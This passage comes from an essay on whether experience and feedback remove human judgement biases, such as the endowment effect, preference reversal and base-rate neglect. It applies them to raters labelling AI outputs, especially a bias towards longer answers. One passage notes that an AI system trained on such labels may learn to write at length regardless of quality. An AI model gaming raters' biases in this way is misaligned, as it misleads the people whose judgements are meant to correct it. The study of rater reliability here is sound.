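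Taking the price from the middle of the group removes this distortion. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden did this in an experiment designed to tell the hypotheses apart, reported in *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?* (2003). They found that the gap between buying and selling prices still shrank, so the earlier results were not entirely a product of the auction rules, but they also found direct evidence of shaping in auctions for lotteries. List and Shogren (1999) found less shaping in auctions of sandwiches that carried some risk of food poisoning. Bidders followed prices only slightly, and not at all when they had fuller information about the food.

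Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016), in *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, tested how asking prices change without market discipline. They gave some participants a lottery ticket that paid £2 with 80% probability and £9 otherwise, for an average of £3.40. These participants traded alongside people with better tickets, in a mixture chosen to keep the market price between £7 and £9. Nearly all holders of the poorer ticket sold it at this generous price in almost every round, so they had no costly mistake to correct. Their average asking price still rose from £4.64 to £5.67 over eight rounds. In ordinary markets for the same ticket, the average asking price fell from £4.25 to £3.83.

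The researchers then restored market discipline by putting the holders of the poor ticket in a market of their own, where asking too much meant failing to sell. Compared with the ordinary markets at the same stage, the price was £1.38 higher in the first round and still £0.74 higher after eight rounds, so roughly half the difference remained. However, participants had lowered their asking prices when they joined the new market, before they saw any price there. Isoni and colleagues take this as a sign that people have underlying values of some kind, and they reject the extreme view that preferences are completely malleable.

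In *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?* (2008), Tufano examined how whole groups drift. He assigned 200 students at random to 32 small markets, in which they named the payment they would need to drink 60 ml of a mixture of vinegar and Lucozade, a soft drink. They did this six times. He describes the simplest form of shaping with the equation

next bid = current bid + θ × (last price − current bid)

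where θ, a number from 0 to 1, is the fraction of the distance that a person moves each time. With θ = 0.2 and a constant price of £7, a bid of £6 rises to £6.67 after five adjustments.

The group averages moved apart, although under the discovered preference hypothesis they should have stayed about equal, because students were assigned to groups at random. The total variation in bids fell by only about 10%, but the share due to differences between groups rose from 17% in the first round to 57% in the last. Tufano had also tried to influence the starting bids with arbitrary prices, and this had no effect. The groups therefore seem to have drifted apart because of chance differences in who belonged to each and what prices they set.

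### When choices and valuations disagree

A second bias, preference reversal, also tests whether repetition improves judgement in general. It occurs when a person chooses one option over another but puts a higher value on the option she rejected. The standard experiment uses two bets. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, offered 175 students a long shot, with a 19% chance of winning £18, and a safer bet, with an 81% chance of winning £4. The average payouts are close, at £3.42 and £3.24. Students valued each bet in six rounds of buying auctions and six rounds of selling auctions, then chose between the two bets.

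The gap between buying and selling prices shrank, as in earlier studies. The average gap fell from £1.46 in the first round to £0.53 in the sixth for the long shot, and from £0.60 to £0.40 for the safer bet. Preference reversals were about as common at the end as at the beginning.

| Number of students, out of 175 | Selling, round 1 | Selling, round 6 | Buying, round 1 | Buying, round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
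| Chose the safer bet but valued the long shot more | 49 | 42 | 39 | 41 |
| Chose the long shot but valued the safer bet more | 10 | 19 | 10 | 12 |
| All reversals | 59 | 61 | 49 | 53 |

In the selling auctions, the reversals became somewhat more evenly split between the two kinds, but their total did not fall. This matters for the discovered preference hypothesis because the same people reduced one bias and kept the other in the same auctions. The students chose only once, so repeated choosing might have brought their choices and valuations into line. The researchers think this is unlikely because other studies find that people become more cautious over a long series of choices. They would then pick the safer bet more often, which would produce more reversals of the usual kind.

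Loomes and colleagues suggest that the two biases have different causes. Part of the gap between buying and selling prices probably comes from a bargaining habit of asking high and offering low. This habit can cost people money in these auctions, so they have reason to drop it as they learn the rules. Overvaluing the long shot may come from how people arrive at a value. For example, they may start from the £18 prize and adjust downwards too little for the small chance of winning it. Someone who understands the auction perfectly can still do this, because she cannot tell from the market price that she has overvalued the bet.

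A length bias looks more like the second case, since length may affect a rater's impression of quality as she reads, no matter how well she knows the procedure.

Chu and Chu reported in 1990 that people soon stopped making preference reversals when each one led to a series of forced trades that lost them money. Loomes and colleagues accept this result but doubt that we can learn much from it about ordinary markets, where people rarely face such an immediate and obvious penalty. Chu and Chu's result suggests that the bias can be corrected, but repetition alone may not correct it.

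Experience can also replace one bias with another. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones*, ran two experiments on preference reversals in repeated auctions. A moderate amount of trading eliminated the usual reversal. With further trading, the opposite reversal appeared, and people's valuations of the long shot were too low to match their choices. The researchers found little evidence that people were following prices, but strong evidence that they lowered their bids after a bad result.

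That reaction could explain both stages. A long shot usually loses, so people who mark down whatever has just disappointed them will mark it down often. At first this offsets their tendency to overvalue it, but later they come to undervalue it. A study that stopped when the two effects balanced would have reported that experience removes the bias. In the 2007 experiment, nobody played out a bet until the end, so the students had no losses of this kind to react to. Similarly, a rater who has lost several marks for choosing long answers might begin to choose short ones even when they leave out something important. Her b would pass through zero and become negative.

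Professional experience does not always remove biases either. List (2002), in *Preference Reversals of a Different Kind*, found that professional sportscard dealers could value a larger bundle of cards below a smaller one, although adding cards to a bundle should never lower its value. Experience in the same trade had appeared to remove the endowment effect.

Errors of this type tend to depend on whether people see the options separately or together. In 1999, Hsee and colleagues gave the example of a political candidate who would bring 1,000 jobs to a district and another who would bring 5,000 but had been convicted of drunk driving. People who judged the candidates separately favoured the first, while people who saw them side by side favoured the second, probably because a number of jobs is hard to assess without another to compare it with. Raters who compare two answers have some protection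 against this kind of error, unlike raters who score one answer at a time.

### Chess players' ratings

The six or eight rounds in the auction studies may be too few, and a market price may be poor feedback. Tournament chess has neither limitation, because players compete for years and after their games receive an updated Elo rating, a public measure of playing strength based on their results. Heck, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, surveyed 3,388 rated players from 22 countries, aged 5 to 88, in a study and a replication. On average, the players had 18.8 years of tournament experience and put their own ability 89 points above their rating.

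The Elo system converts a difference in ratings, D, into the share of points that the stronger player should expect to win, with a draw counting as half a point:

expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

This is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale. A difference of 89 rating points gives an expected share of 62.5%, so the average player expected to win about five points for every three won by an equally rated opponent, when they should have expected an even split. In the units of the worked example, the error is about 0.51 in log-odds, almost the same as a length bias of b = 0.5.

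A year later, only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the level they had claimed, which is evidence against the explanation that their ratings lagged behind their true strength because they were still improving. The lowest-rated players overestimated themselves most, and the top-rated players were accurate on average. Signs of overconfidence appeared in every social and demographic group in the study.

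The result shows that a shared bias can survive many years of accurate feedback, but the feedback may still have reduced players' overconfidence. Everyone in the study had a rating, so there was no unrated group for comparison. The top players' accuracy could also be due to selection, if people who judge themselves accurately are more likely to become strong players.

Opinions about oneself may also change less in response to feedback than other judgements do. People like to think well of themselves, and a player can blame a poor rating on tiredness or bad luck. A rater has no personal interest in whether the longer of two answers is better. Chess players also lose very little by overestimating their strength, since their results depend on their moves and not on their opinion of their own rating. The market discipline hypothesis would not predict a correction in these conditions.

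Overconfidence may come from a lack of knowledge as well as from vanity. The psychologist David Dunning attributes the pattern to a lack of knowledge in *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?*, an APS Observer article about the chess study. He says that people who lack a skill also lack what they would need to notice the gap. This could affect raters too. A rater who cannot tell which of two medical answers is correct will also find it hard to tell when length has misled her.

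Dunning and Carmen Sanchez have also proposed that complete beginners are fairly cautious, become highly overconfident after a little experience, and stay that way until their skill catches up. If raters follow this pattern, they may rely most on their first impressions in the weeks just after training, when a developer is likely to consider them ready for unsupervised work.

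## The view that it depends on what the task lets people learn

Results from Loomes and colleagues' auctions and List's sportscard dealers suggest that experience can weaken one bias and leave another in place. On the third view, such mixed results are normal because people learn the regularities that their work lets them see. Experience therefore corrects a bias only where the work makes the error visible.

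This is close to the standard view among psychologists who study experts. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that people become skilled at making decisions only under conditions that can be specified. The disagreement is mostly about what those conditions are and whether a particular job meets them.

### Kind and wicked environments

Robin Hogarth, who studied how people learn to make judgements, distinguished kind learning environments, where feedback is accurate and reliable, from wicked ones, where it is absent or biased. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), a Learning Spy article for teachers, gives his example of a kind environment, the work of a meteorologist. His example of a wicked one, retold in Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), is an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that a patient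 was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, he infected them. His predictions kept coming true, so more experience could only have made him more confident.

Accurate feedback can also mislead people. Hogarth et al. (2015), in *Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*, distinguish the setting in which people learn from the one in which they apply what they have learned. Reasoning from a sample normally relies on both settings drawing on the same population of cases. When they don't, a person can draw a sensible conclusion from the cases she has seen and still be wrong about later ones.

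Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree when they began working together. Klein had studied fire commanders, who often made good decisions by considering a single plan and imagining how it would play out. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and stayed confident in his impressions even when statistics from the training school showed that they predicted almost nothing. They eventually agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must have stable links between cues that a person could notice and what happens afterwards. The person must also have the chance to learn those links through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

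Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before blood tests did, although at first they could not explain how. Stock-picking fails the first condition, a regular environment, because if public information predicted a share's future price, the price would already reflect it. An environment can be regular even when individual outcomes are uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but their skill improves their results over time.

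Kahneman and Klein are fairly optimistic about people who meet both conditions. They think people with enough experience and rapid feedback will find simple, valid cues, unless the feedback is misleading. But the conditions may hold for one part of a job and fail for another, which they call fractionated expertise. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well but signs of fraud badly. People's confidence doesn't reliably show where their skill ends, so a rater who has become good at spotting faulty code may feel just as sure when she judges which of two pieces of personal advice is better.

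### Forecasting rain and predicting lawsuits

Weather forecasters who give a probability of rain are the usual example of people who meet the conditions. They make the same kind of forecast every day and soon find out whether it rained. Researchers check whether these forecasts are calibrated, meaning that it rains on 30% of the days when the forecast is 30%, and likewise for other probabilities. Murphy and Winkler's *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977) concluded that American forecasters could state such probabilities reliably. *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* also found the US National Weather Service's rain forecasts relatively well calibrated and unbiased.

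*Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared a commercial broadcaster's forecasts for 42 American locations over 14 months with hourly rainfall records. For same-day forecasts from 40% to 90%, the difference between the forecast and how often it rained was within the range expected by chance. Low forecasts were much less accurate. The broadcaster gave a 20% chance of same-day rain 4,930 times, but it rained on only 5.5% of those occasions.

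Calibration is not enough to show skill, because someone who gave the long-run average every day would also be well calibrated. Bickel and Kim therefore calculated a skill score:

skill = 1 − (mean squared error of the forecasts) / (mean squared error of always giving the average)

The score was 35.9% for same-day forecasts and fell to 0.4% for forecasts seven days ahead. At eight days it was −12.0%, worse than always forecasting the average. The broadcaster's staff rarely adjusted forecasts more than six days ahead, and Bickel and Kim infer that human forecasters added considerable skill to the nearer ones. That inference is uncertain because nearer forecasts are easier anyway.

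The errors at low probabilities may also have come from how forecasters entered their forecasts. They did not set the probability directly but changed a verbal description, such as "partly cloudy", and software adjusted the numbers to fit. The software seems to have treated all probabilities below 30% as much the same, because they all counted as dry. If so, forecasters were not choosing between 5% and 20%, and experience could not have taught them to choose better. Even for the good forecasts, these studies show only that working forecasters are well calibrated. The studies did not follow anyone from the first day on the job, so they cannot establish how forecasters became well calibrated.

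By contrast, lawyers with more years of experience were no better calibrated when predicting the outcomes of their own cases. *Insightful or Wishful* (2010) compared lawyers' estimates of how likely they were to achieve a stated goal in a case with the eventual results, and found that the lawyers were overconfident. Asking some of them to think of reasons they might fail did not help. A lawsuit can take a long time to produce a result, no two are alike, and a lawyer who never wrote down her original estimate has little to compare the result with. The study did not vary these features, however, so it cannot show which of them prevented learning, and overconfidence about one's own work may be unusually hard to correct.

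### When nobody checks the rejected cases

Some jobs give people plenty of prompt feedback, but only on some of their decisions. Einhorn and Hogarth published a model of this problem in 1978 and summarised it in *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981). An employer sees how the applicants she hired turn out, but usually cannot see how the rejected ones would have done.

Suppose an assessor with no skill accepts 100 cases at random from a pool of 200 in which 60% are good, and rejects the rest.

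| | Good cases | Bad cases | What the assessor finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 accepted | 60 | 40 | All the results |
| 100 rejected | 60 | 40 | Nothing |

The assessor was right in 100 of the 200 cases, which is no better than tossing a coin. She accepted 60 good cases and rejected 40 bad ones. Her record looks respectable, though, because 60 of the 100 cases she accepted turned out well, and she may rate her own accuracy even higher than that. *Why don't they learn*, a commentary on hiring, suggests that managers probably assume their rejections were correct. An assessor who assumes this will count all 100 rejections as correct and credit herself with 160 correct decisions out of 200.

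Acting on a judgement can improve the record further. If the accepted cases are new employees and good training prevents 10 of the 40 failures, her success rate rises to 70%, although her judgement has not improved. Einhorn and Hogarth give the example of a waiter who thinks he can tell which customers will tip well and serves them better. They do tip well, but perhaps because of the service. He could find out by giving good service to some customers he expects to tip badly and poor service to some he expects to tip well. This might cost him money, so he has a reason not to try it.

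In their model, people could become and remain overconfident in poor judgement under a wide range of conditions. More experience does not help, because it adds feedback of the same kind.

### Money and time

Raising the stakes may not be enough to overcome these obstacles. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 studies that varied how much participants could earn by performing well, and most often found no effect on average performance. They chose the studies informally and warn readers to treat their conclusions as conjectures, but they included both studies in which incentives helped and studies in which they did not.

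Money helped most when the task needed extra effort. In one experiment, people studied a list of 28 checks that accountants make. Paying for correct answers raised the number they could recall from 9.8 to 12.0, but raised the number they could recognise on a new list only from 15.8 to 16.3. In another, participants predicted which students had won honours, with the help of a formula that was right 70% of the time. Unpaid participants mostly followed the formula and got 66% right, while those paid for performance tended to abandon it and got 63%.

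Incentives reduced some judgement errors, including the influence of arbitrary starting numbers. But Camerer and Hogarth note that no replicated study had made violations of rationality disappear purely by raising incentives. This suggests that paying raters more for accuracy would mainly reduce careless errors. A rater who reads both answers attentively and still mistakes length for quality may not know how to improve by trying harder.

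Camerer and Hogarth also argue that the effect of incentives depends on the knowledge people bring to a task, which they call cognitive capital. This includes rules of thumb, methods of calculation and familiarity with the subject. Useful capital probably takes days of reflection or years of education to build, while most experiments last one to three hours, so a bias that survives eight rounds of an auction might disappear over a longer period. The lawyers' results suggest that time alone is not enough. Some skills also come quickly. Kahneman and Klein point out that a child does not need thousands of examples to learn to tell dogs from cats. With good enough feedback, raters might learn to discount length well within a six-week contract.

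### Do raters meet the conditions?

The effect of feedback depends first on whether a response's features are reliably linked to its quality, which varies with the request. A program either runs or fails, and an arithmetic answer is right or wrong, so a rater can learn which features go with correctness. When the choice between two responses is mainly a matter of taste, there may be no stable link to learn.

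Regularity can also strengthen a bias. In *JudgmentBench*, the better outputs tended to be longer. Suppose the longer answer is better in 70 of every 100 check items. A rater who always picks the longer answer will score 70%, more than a colleague who ignores length and recognises the better answer 65% of the time. Even if the feedback is prompt and the reference answers are right, it would teach raters to rely on length, and their labels would be wrong whenever the longer answer was worse.

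The short cut also stops working when the outputs change. Developers collect labels to change the AI system, so raters may later judge answers from a system that has learned to write at length regardless of quality. If the longer answer is then better only half the time, the first rater's score drops to 50% while her colleague's stays at 65%. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who found that experts did better in fields where the things they judged stayed the same. His examples of successful experts included livestock judges and grain inspectors. Raters are in a worse position because their own labels help change what they later judge.

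How quickly raters get feedback depends on how the developer runs the work. The software can show the reference answer as soon as a rater finishes a check item. If results arrive in weekly batches instead, a rater who labels 60 pairs a day may have judged 300 more pairs before she sees her results. By then she will probably have forgotten what attracted her to the wrong answer.

The small share of labels that anyone checks is probably the greatest obstacle to learning about a moderate bias. Suppose 5% of a rater's pairs are check items, and a fifth of those resemble the worked example, where the worse answer is longer. In 1,000 labels she meets 10 such items. With b = 0.5 she will get about 5.3 of them wrong on average, compared with 4.0 if she had no length bias. She won't notice about one extra error in 1,000 labels unless somebody adds up the errors across many raters and explains the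 pattern.

Developers may also choose the wrong labels to check. A strong shared bias makes raters agree, so if developers concentrated on pairs where raters disagree, which seems efficient, they would do the least checking on pairs where most raters made the same mistake. Raters would then have no reason to doubt those labels. The assessor has the same problem with rejected applicants.

A rater faces no consequence for a wrong label unless the developer penalizes it. Kahneman and Klein observe that people in professions with clear feedback and direct consequences for error, such as engineers and weather forecasters, seem to know the limits of their expertise. Penalties on check items would give raters some of that feedback and consequence, but would not make the other 95% of labels more informative. If raters earn a fixed amount per label, they would also, like the waiter, have to give up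 income now to study their mistakes and judge better later.

On the conditional view, raters who get immediate results on check items should become better at catching factual errors and faulty code. But they could easily keep a bias towards length, formatting or confident tone, because those features often occur in good answers and it is hard to tell from a single mistake what caused it.

### Can the view be wrong?

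A critic may object that this theory can explain any result, because researchers can call the environment kind if people improve and wicked if they don't. Einhorn and Hogarth make a similar complaint about explanations of behaviour in terms of costs and benefits, which become tautological when researchers supply the costs and benefits after seeing the behaviour. Kahneman and Klein themselves reason backwards from failure when they discuss Philip Tetlock's finding that experts were no better than newspaper readers at long-range political forecasts. They take the consistency of this failure as a sign that the environment is unpredictable.

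Some results are hard to explain with this theory. By Kahneman and Klein's account, baseball scouts had ample opportunity to learn, yet they paid too much attention to how a player looked, which resembles a rater's attention to length. Chess players also remain overconfident after years of accurate ratings. A defender can reply that the error does the players very little harm, but Kahneman and Klein do not list harm from errors among their necessary conditions. If defenders add a new condition whenever a bias survives, no result can count against the theory.

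To avoid this, researchers would have to classify the task before measuring any learning. They could estimate its regularity without looking at raters' performance by testing how well a statistical formula predicts the reference answers from features of the outputs. The delay before feedback and the share of labels checked are easy to record. The researchers could then randomly assign raters to one of two sets of check items, one in which the longer answer is usually better and one in which it is better exactly half the time. Both groups would get the same amount of feedback, equally fast, and then judge the same new pairs without feedback.

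| View | Length bias b where longer is usually better | Length bias b where length is uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| Experience removes biases | Falls | Falls |
| Repetition leaves biases in place | Little change | Little change |
| It depends on what the task lets people learn | Stays or rises | Falls |

The researchers would also need to say in advance how many check items would be enough, or a defender of the conditional view could blame a failure on too little practice. If b then stayed the same in the second group, after prompt feedback on plenty of pairs where length did not predict quality, the view would have failed a fair test.

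## Whether feedback shows people why they were wrong

Plott's hypothesis predicts that people improve when they get feedback on their choices, but it does not specify what the feedback has to contain. Outcome feedback, which tells a rater only whether she was right, is the cheapest kind for a developer to provide. Someone who thinks experience removes biases will expect a rater who is repeatedly told she was wrong to work out why eventually. On the conditional view, she can do this only if the feedback reveals the reason, and outcome feedback reveals very little when the reason is a moderate length bias.

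### A bias that barely changes the score

Suppose a developer builds fair check items. The two answers in each pair differ in quality by 0.4 and in length by one unit, and the longer answer is better exactly half the time. The table shows how often raters with different length biases choose the worse answer.

| Length bias b | Errors where the longer answer is worse | Errors where the longer answer is better | Overall accuracy |
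|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.1% | 40.1% | 59.9% |
| 0.25 | 46.3% | 34.3% | 59.7% |
| 0.5 | 52.5% | 28.9% | 59.3% |
| 1 | 64.6% | 19.8% | 57.8% |

The bias barely changes the rater's overall score because its effects nearly cancel. With b = 0.5, the rater makes about 12 more errors per hundred pairs when the longer answer is worse and about 11 fewer when it is better. Accuracy falls only from 59.9% to 59.3%, and a supervisor would need about 30,000 check items to separate those figures by two standard errors. If 5% of labels are check items and the rater judges 60 pairs a day, collecting that many would take about 40 years.

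Sorting the check items by length works much better. If the longer answer is worse in 25 items and better in another 25, she will make about 13 errors in the first group and 7 in the second. This difference is still about 1.75 standard errors, slightly less than researchers usually require to rule out chance. About 130 check items would give the supervisor an 80% chance of detecting the bias, but a six-week contract at 60 pairs a day provides only about 90 check items. He must also already suspect that length influences her. If he sorts the items by twenty features that have no influence on her, he should expect about one to pass the usual test by luck.

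The rater doesn't have such a table. She chose the longer answer in about 13 of every 20 mistakes, compared with 10 for an unbiased rater. A fair coin gives 13 or more heads in 20 tosses about 13% of the time, so she has little reason to see a pattern even if she is looking for one.

Outcome feedback may still be useful, because a statistical model fitted to a few thousand verdicts would recover b fairly well. A person might also learn it gradually without ever putting it into words. Experiments are needed to find out whether people do, and one recent study gave participants much more feedback than any rater gets, in a form that was easier to interpret.

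### Two hundred rounds of the same problem

In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024) told 64 students about 100 projects, of which 15 were successes. A test gave a positive result for 80% of the successes and 20% of the failures. The students had to state the chance that a project was a success after a positive test and after a negative one. Since 12 successes and 17 failures would test positive, the right answer is 12 out of 29, or 41%, for a positive test and 4% for a negative test.

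In the opening round, 56.3% of the students answered 80% and 20%. These answers match the accuracy of the test but don't account for how rare successes are, an error called base-rate neglect. Only 4.7% answered correctly. The students then faced the same problem for another 199 rounds. In each round, the computer drew a project at random and showed the test result and whether the project had succeeded. A list on the screen recorded all earlier rounds. Accurate answers raised a student's chance of earning $25.

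The students' average answer for a positive test fell from 64% to 54%, so on average they still thought success was more likely than failure. Most of the drop came in the first 100 rounds. By the end, 36% of the students gave answers within ten percentage points of the frequencies they had observed, but 34% were still within ten points of the answer that base-rate neglect would give.

Another 64 students did the same task without knowing how many projects were successes or how accurate the test was, so they could learn only from the feedback. Their average answer reached 46%, and they ended up closer to the truth than the students who knew these figures. The difference came from those who knew the figures and had begun by neglecting the base rate. The others who knew the figures finished about as close to the right answer as the students who did not.

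The researchers attribute this to an incorrect mental model, a misunderstanding of the problem that also makes people confident in their answer. To test the role of confidence, they ran a version in which the computer told students after one round that their answers were wrong, but not why. The average answer for a positive test then fell to 43%. Students who had begun with base-rate neglect learned about as well as everyone else, so they had been able to learn all along.

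Confidence also made participants pay less attention to the feedback. In another version, they could fix their answers for all the remaining rounds at any time, although this did not let them leave early. Only half of those who knew the figures chose to see more than 20 rounds of feedback, compared with 94% of those who did not. When the computer calculated and displayed the share of positive tests that had turned out to be successes, the averages improved to 44% with the figures and 41% without them. Even then, 8% of those who knew the figures gave the base-rate-neglect answers in both the first and last rounds.

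To compare the two obstacles, Esponda and colleagues used a simple model of learning:

final answer = (η × p₀ + σ × n × f) / (η + σ × n)

Here p₀ is the initial answer and f is the frequency observed in n cases. Confidence, η, is the number of observations the person treats her initial answer as worth, and σ is the share of the observed cases that she takes in. For positive tests, the researchers estimated η at 4.2 and σ at 0.10 among students who knew the figures, and η at 2.2 and σ at 0.18 among those who did not. A typical student saw about 59 positive tests. With an initial answer of 64% and an observed frequency of 41%, the formula gives 51% for students who knew the figures, fairly close to their actual 54%. If their confidence had been the same but they had been as attentive as the other group, it would give 48%, and with full attention, 43%. The estimates of attention assume that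 students who saw the ready-made frequencies took all of them in, which probably overstates how much they took in.

The experiment with the "incorrect" message is some evidence against the view that people must hear why they were wrong, because the message gave no reason. But students learned from it that their whole approach was wrong, whereas a rater who fails a check item learns only that one choice was wrong, which often happens to unbiased raters too. Once the students doubted their method, they could also find the right answer by counting, while a rater who doubts hers still has to guess which of many features biased her choices.

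Esponda and colleagues tested the idea on a second mistake, with 130 participants in each version. A participant and a computer each voted for either a certain $6 or a gamble that paid $10 or nothing. The gamble went ahead only if both voted for it, and participants knew that the computer voted for it only when it was going to pay $10, so voting for the gamble could never pay less than $6. People who saw the problem as a choice between safety and risk missed this and felt fairly sure of themselves. After 99 rounds, 56.9% of participants who had started with the figures voted for the gamble, compared with 74.6% of those who had started without them. When the researchers made the description of the options more complicated, participants with the figures were less confident, and 70.0% of them ended up voting for the gamble.

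Raters may be worse off than these participants, who faced an identical problem every time. A rater sees new texts in every pair and has to work out which earlier pairs were similar. It is also unclear whether confidence preserves a length bias in the same way. People can state and defend the reasoning behind base-rate neglect, but length may affect a rater's impression of an answer without her forming any view about length.

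### Data that people think irrelevant

In *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2023) propose a theory of when people discover their errors. They assume that people track only what seems useful given their own beliefs about how the world works. People abandon those beliefs when something they track turns out to be far more likely under another explanation. If nothing they track would reveal the error, it is "attentionally stable" and can last indefinitely, however much data is available.

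Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues give the example of a patient who takes a useless cold medicine. She is sure that she recovers slowly without it but unsure how fast she recovers with it, so she times her recovery only when she takes it. She would have to time her untreated colds too to discover her error, but she sees no need. A man who uses a useless baldness treatment does discover his error, because he has to keep buying more of it and sees that he is still bald. They call this incidental learning. Something he had to notice anyway contradicted his belief, even though he was not testing it.

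The theory predicts that feedback affects two kinds of length bias differently. A rater who believes that longer answers are better will pay attention to length and find that it predicts nothing on fair check items, but a rater who believes she judges only accuracy has no reason to sort her mistakes by length. She could still learn incidentally if her score were surprisingly low, but with b = 0.5 the bias lowers it by only 0.6 percentage points. In general, the researchers find that errors that leave out something relevant last longer than errors that draw an unnecessary distinction. A bias that raters don't know about would therefore be harder to remove. A developer could test this prediction by asking raters beforehand how much they think length should count.

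Higher stakes do not necessarily help people correct their errors. In some of the researchers' examples, larger and costlier errors are more likely to persist, because a person who is badly wrong sees even less reason to investigate. They cite Indonesian seaweed farmers who kept neglecting the size of the pods they planted, despite having plenty of data that could have shown them it mattered. They also cite the economist Steven Levitt, who found a mistake in a bagel seller's pricing using only the seller's existing records. A supervisor who sorts a rater's check items by length is likewise using existing records to look for a mistake the rater has missed.

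The theory is mostly deductive and depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that people can see how every option would have turned out and can look up any past case, so only inattention can keep them from learning. Raters also lack feedback, because they see the results of only a small share of their labels. The theory also assumes that people give the true explanation no chance until they notice a contradiction. A rater whose instructions include a sentence about length bias probably gives that explanation some chance. If the theory is right, that sentence could help her more than a long series of verdicts, because it gives her a reason to watch for length.

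### Information about oneself and about the task

Psychologists have compared kinds of feedback directly for decades, often using the lens model, which Egon Brunswik devised. In these studies a person predicts something from several cues, such as a job candidate's success from test scores and references. The researchers fit one equation that predicts the outcome from the cues and another that predicts the person's judgements from the same cues. If the equations capture everything systematic, then

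accuracy = G × Re × Rs

Accuracy here is the correlation between judgements and outcomes. Re measures how well the cues predict the outcome, Rs measures how consistently the person follows her own rule, and G measures how closely her rule matches the right one.

A length bias lowers G but can leave accuracy almost unchanged, because it also raises Rs. Suppose the rater in the example states her preferences as numbers, and quality alone determines the right answer, so that Re = 1. With no bias, G is 1 and Rs is 0.22, because her judgements are noisy, so her accuracy is 0.22. With b = 0.5, G falls to 0.62, but Rs rises to 0.33 because she now responds steadily to length as well as quality, and her accuracy is 0.21.

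*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined lens-model results from 259 tasks in 78 papers. The journal version, published under the same title in 2008, covers 249 tasks. People improved with practice. In the 163 tasks with measurements from both the beginning and the end of training, which averaged about 100 trials, the correlation between judgements and outcomes rose by 0.18.

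After allowing for people's starting level and for features of the task, Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that people benefited from outcome feedback or from information about the weights they gave to the cues. Task information, which describes how the cues relate to the outcome, did help. The average gain in G × Rs was 0.35 with task information and 0.28 with no feedback, although the groups started from different levels, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. The advantage was clear only for G × Rs, and Karelaia and Hogarth do not report one for overall accuracy.

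Earlier experiments suggest that outcome feedback helps in simple tasks, such as those with two cues, but not in complex and uncertain ones. Hammond, Summers and Deane found in a 1973 experiment that it could hinder learning. This is probably because people change their rule after every mistake, including mistakes caused by bad luck. A rater who does this with noisy check items would become less consistent without getting closer to the right rule.

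Experience before the study did not bring people closer to the right rule either. Once differences between the tasks were accounted for, experts applied their rules more consistently than novices, but their rules fit the task no better. This is in line with the suspicion that long practice makes a rater's labels more consistent without changing their bias. However, this comparison is between different people, and the experts may not have had years of feedback on these judgements.

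These results complicate the case for explanatory feedback, which combines two kinds of information that the lens-model studies separate. According to *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*, by Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues, a 1989 review by Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor distinguished information about the task, information about the person's own judgement, and information about how the two are related. A supervisor gives a rater information about her own judgement when he tells her how often she chose the longer of two equally good answers, and information about the task when he adds that length should not have counted. According to Karelaia and Hogarth's summary of the review, people learn more from information about the task.

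Participants in lens-model experiments usually begin without knowing which cues matter, so they mostly need to learn the true weights. A rater may already know that length should not count but be unaware that it affects her. Telling her the rule would teach her nothing new, but seeing the count of her own choices might help. The meta-analysis does not settle which kind of information works for this sort of bias. Giving both is safer, and some of the experiments that Karelaia and Hogarth cite found task information more effective when combined with other feedback.

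### How quickly calibration training works

People can respond very quickly to feedback that describes their errors as a pattern. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people comprehensive feedback after each of 11 sessions of 200 probability assessments. Participants learned a great deal, but almost all of the improvement came after the first feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had the same result. The gains carried over to some related tasks but not others.

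Ten further sessions therefore added almost nothing, though they should have helped if people were gradually learning to judge better. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suggest that participants had learned to make simple adjustments to the numbers they reported. People have some sense of when they are right, since their accuracy rises with their stated confidence, but they translate it badly into probabilities. Someone who learns that she is right only 75% of the time when she says 90% can start saying 75%. She needs to be told only once, and she can make this correction without knowing any more about the questions.

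The same treatment might reduce a length bias. A rater who learns that she favours long answers could mentally deduct something for length, and her average b could fall within a day. But her impression of long answers would stay the same, and she could easily deduct too much.

*The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* also compared the two kinds of feedback. People made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions and received feedback before the last three. Feedback on calibration improved their calibration, again in a single step, though this time between the second and third sessions. Simple outcome feedback had very little effect. Calibration is calculated from forecasts and outcomes, so the forecasters who received calibration feedback had no better data than those who were told only the outcomes. They benefited from having someone else summarise the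 data, much as Esponda and colleagues' students did when the computer counted for them.

In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice trained business students for less than half an hour before or during an 11-week forecasting tournament. In the tournament, 153 students made 52 forecasts of American college football games. The more demanding version of this brief training modestly reduced overconfidence. The researchers call their study exploratory, and they estimated the effect by matching similar students, which is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison.

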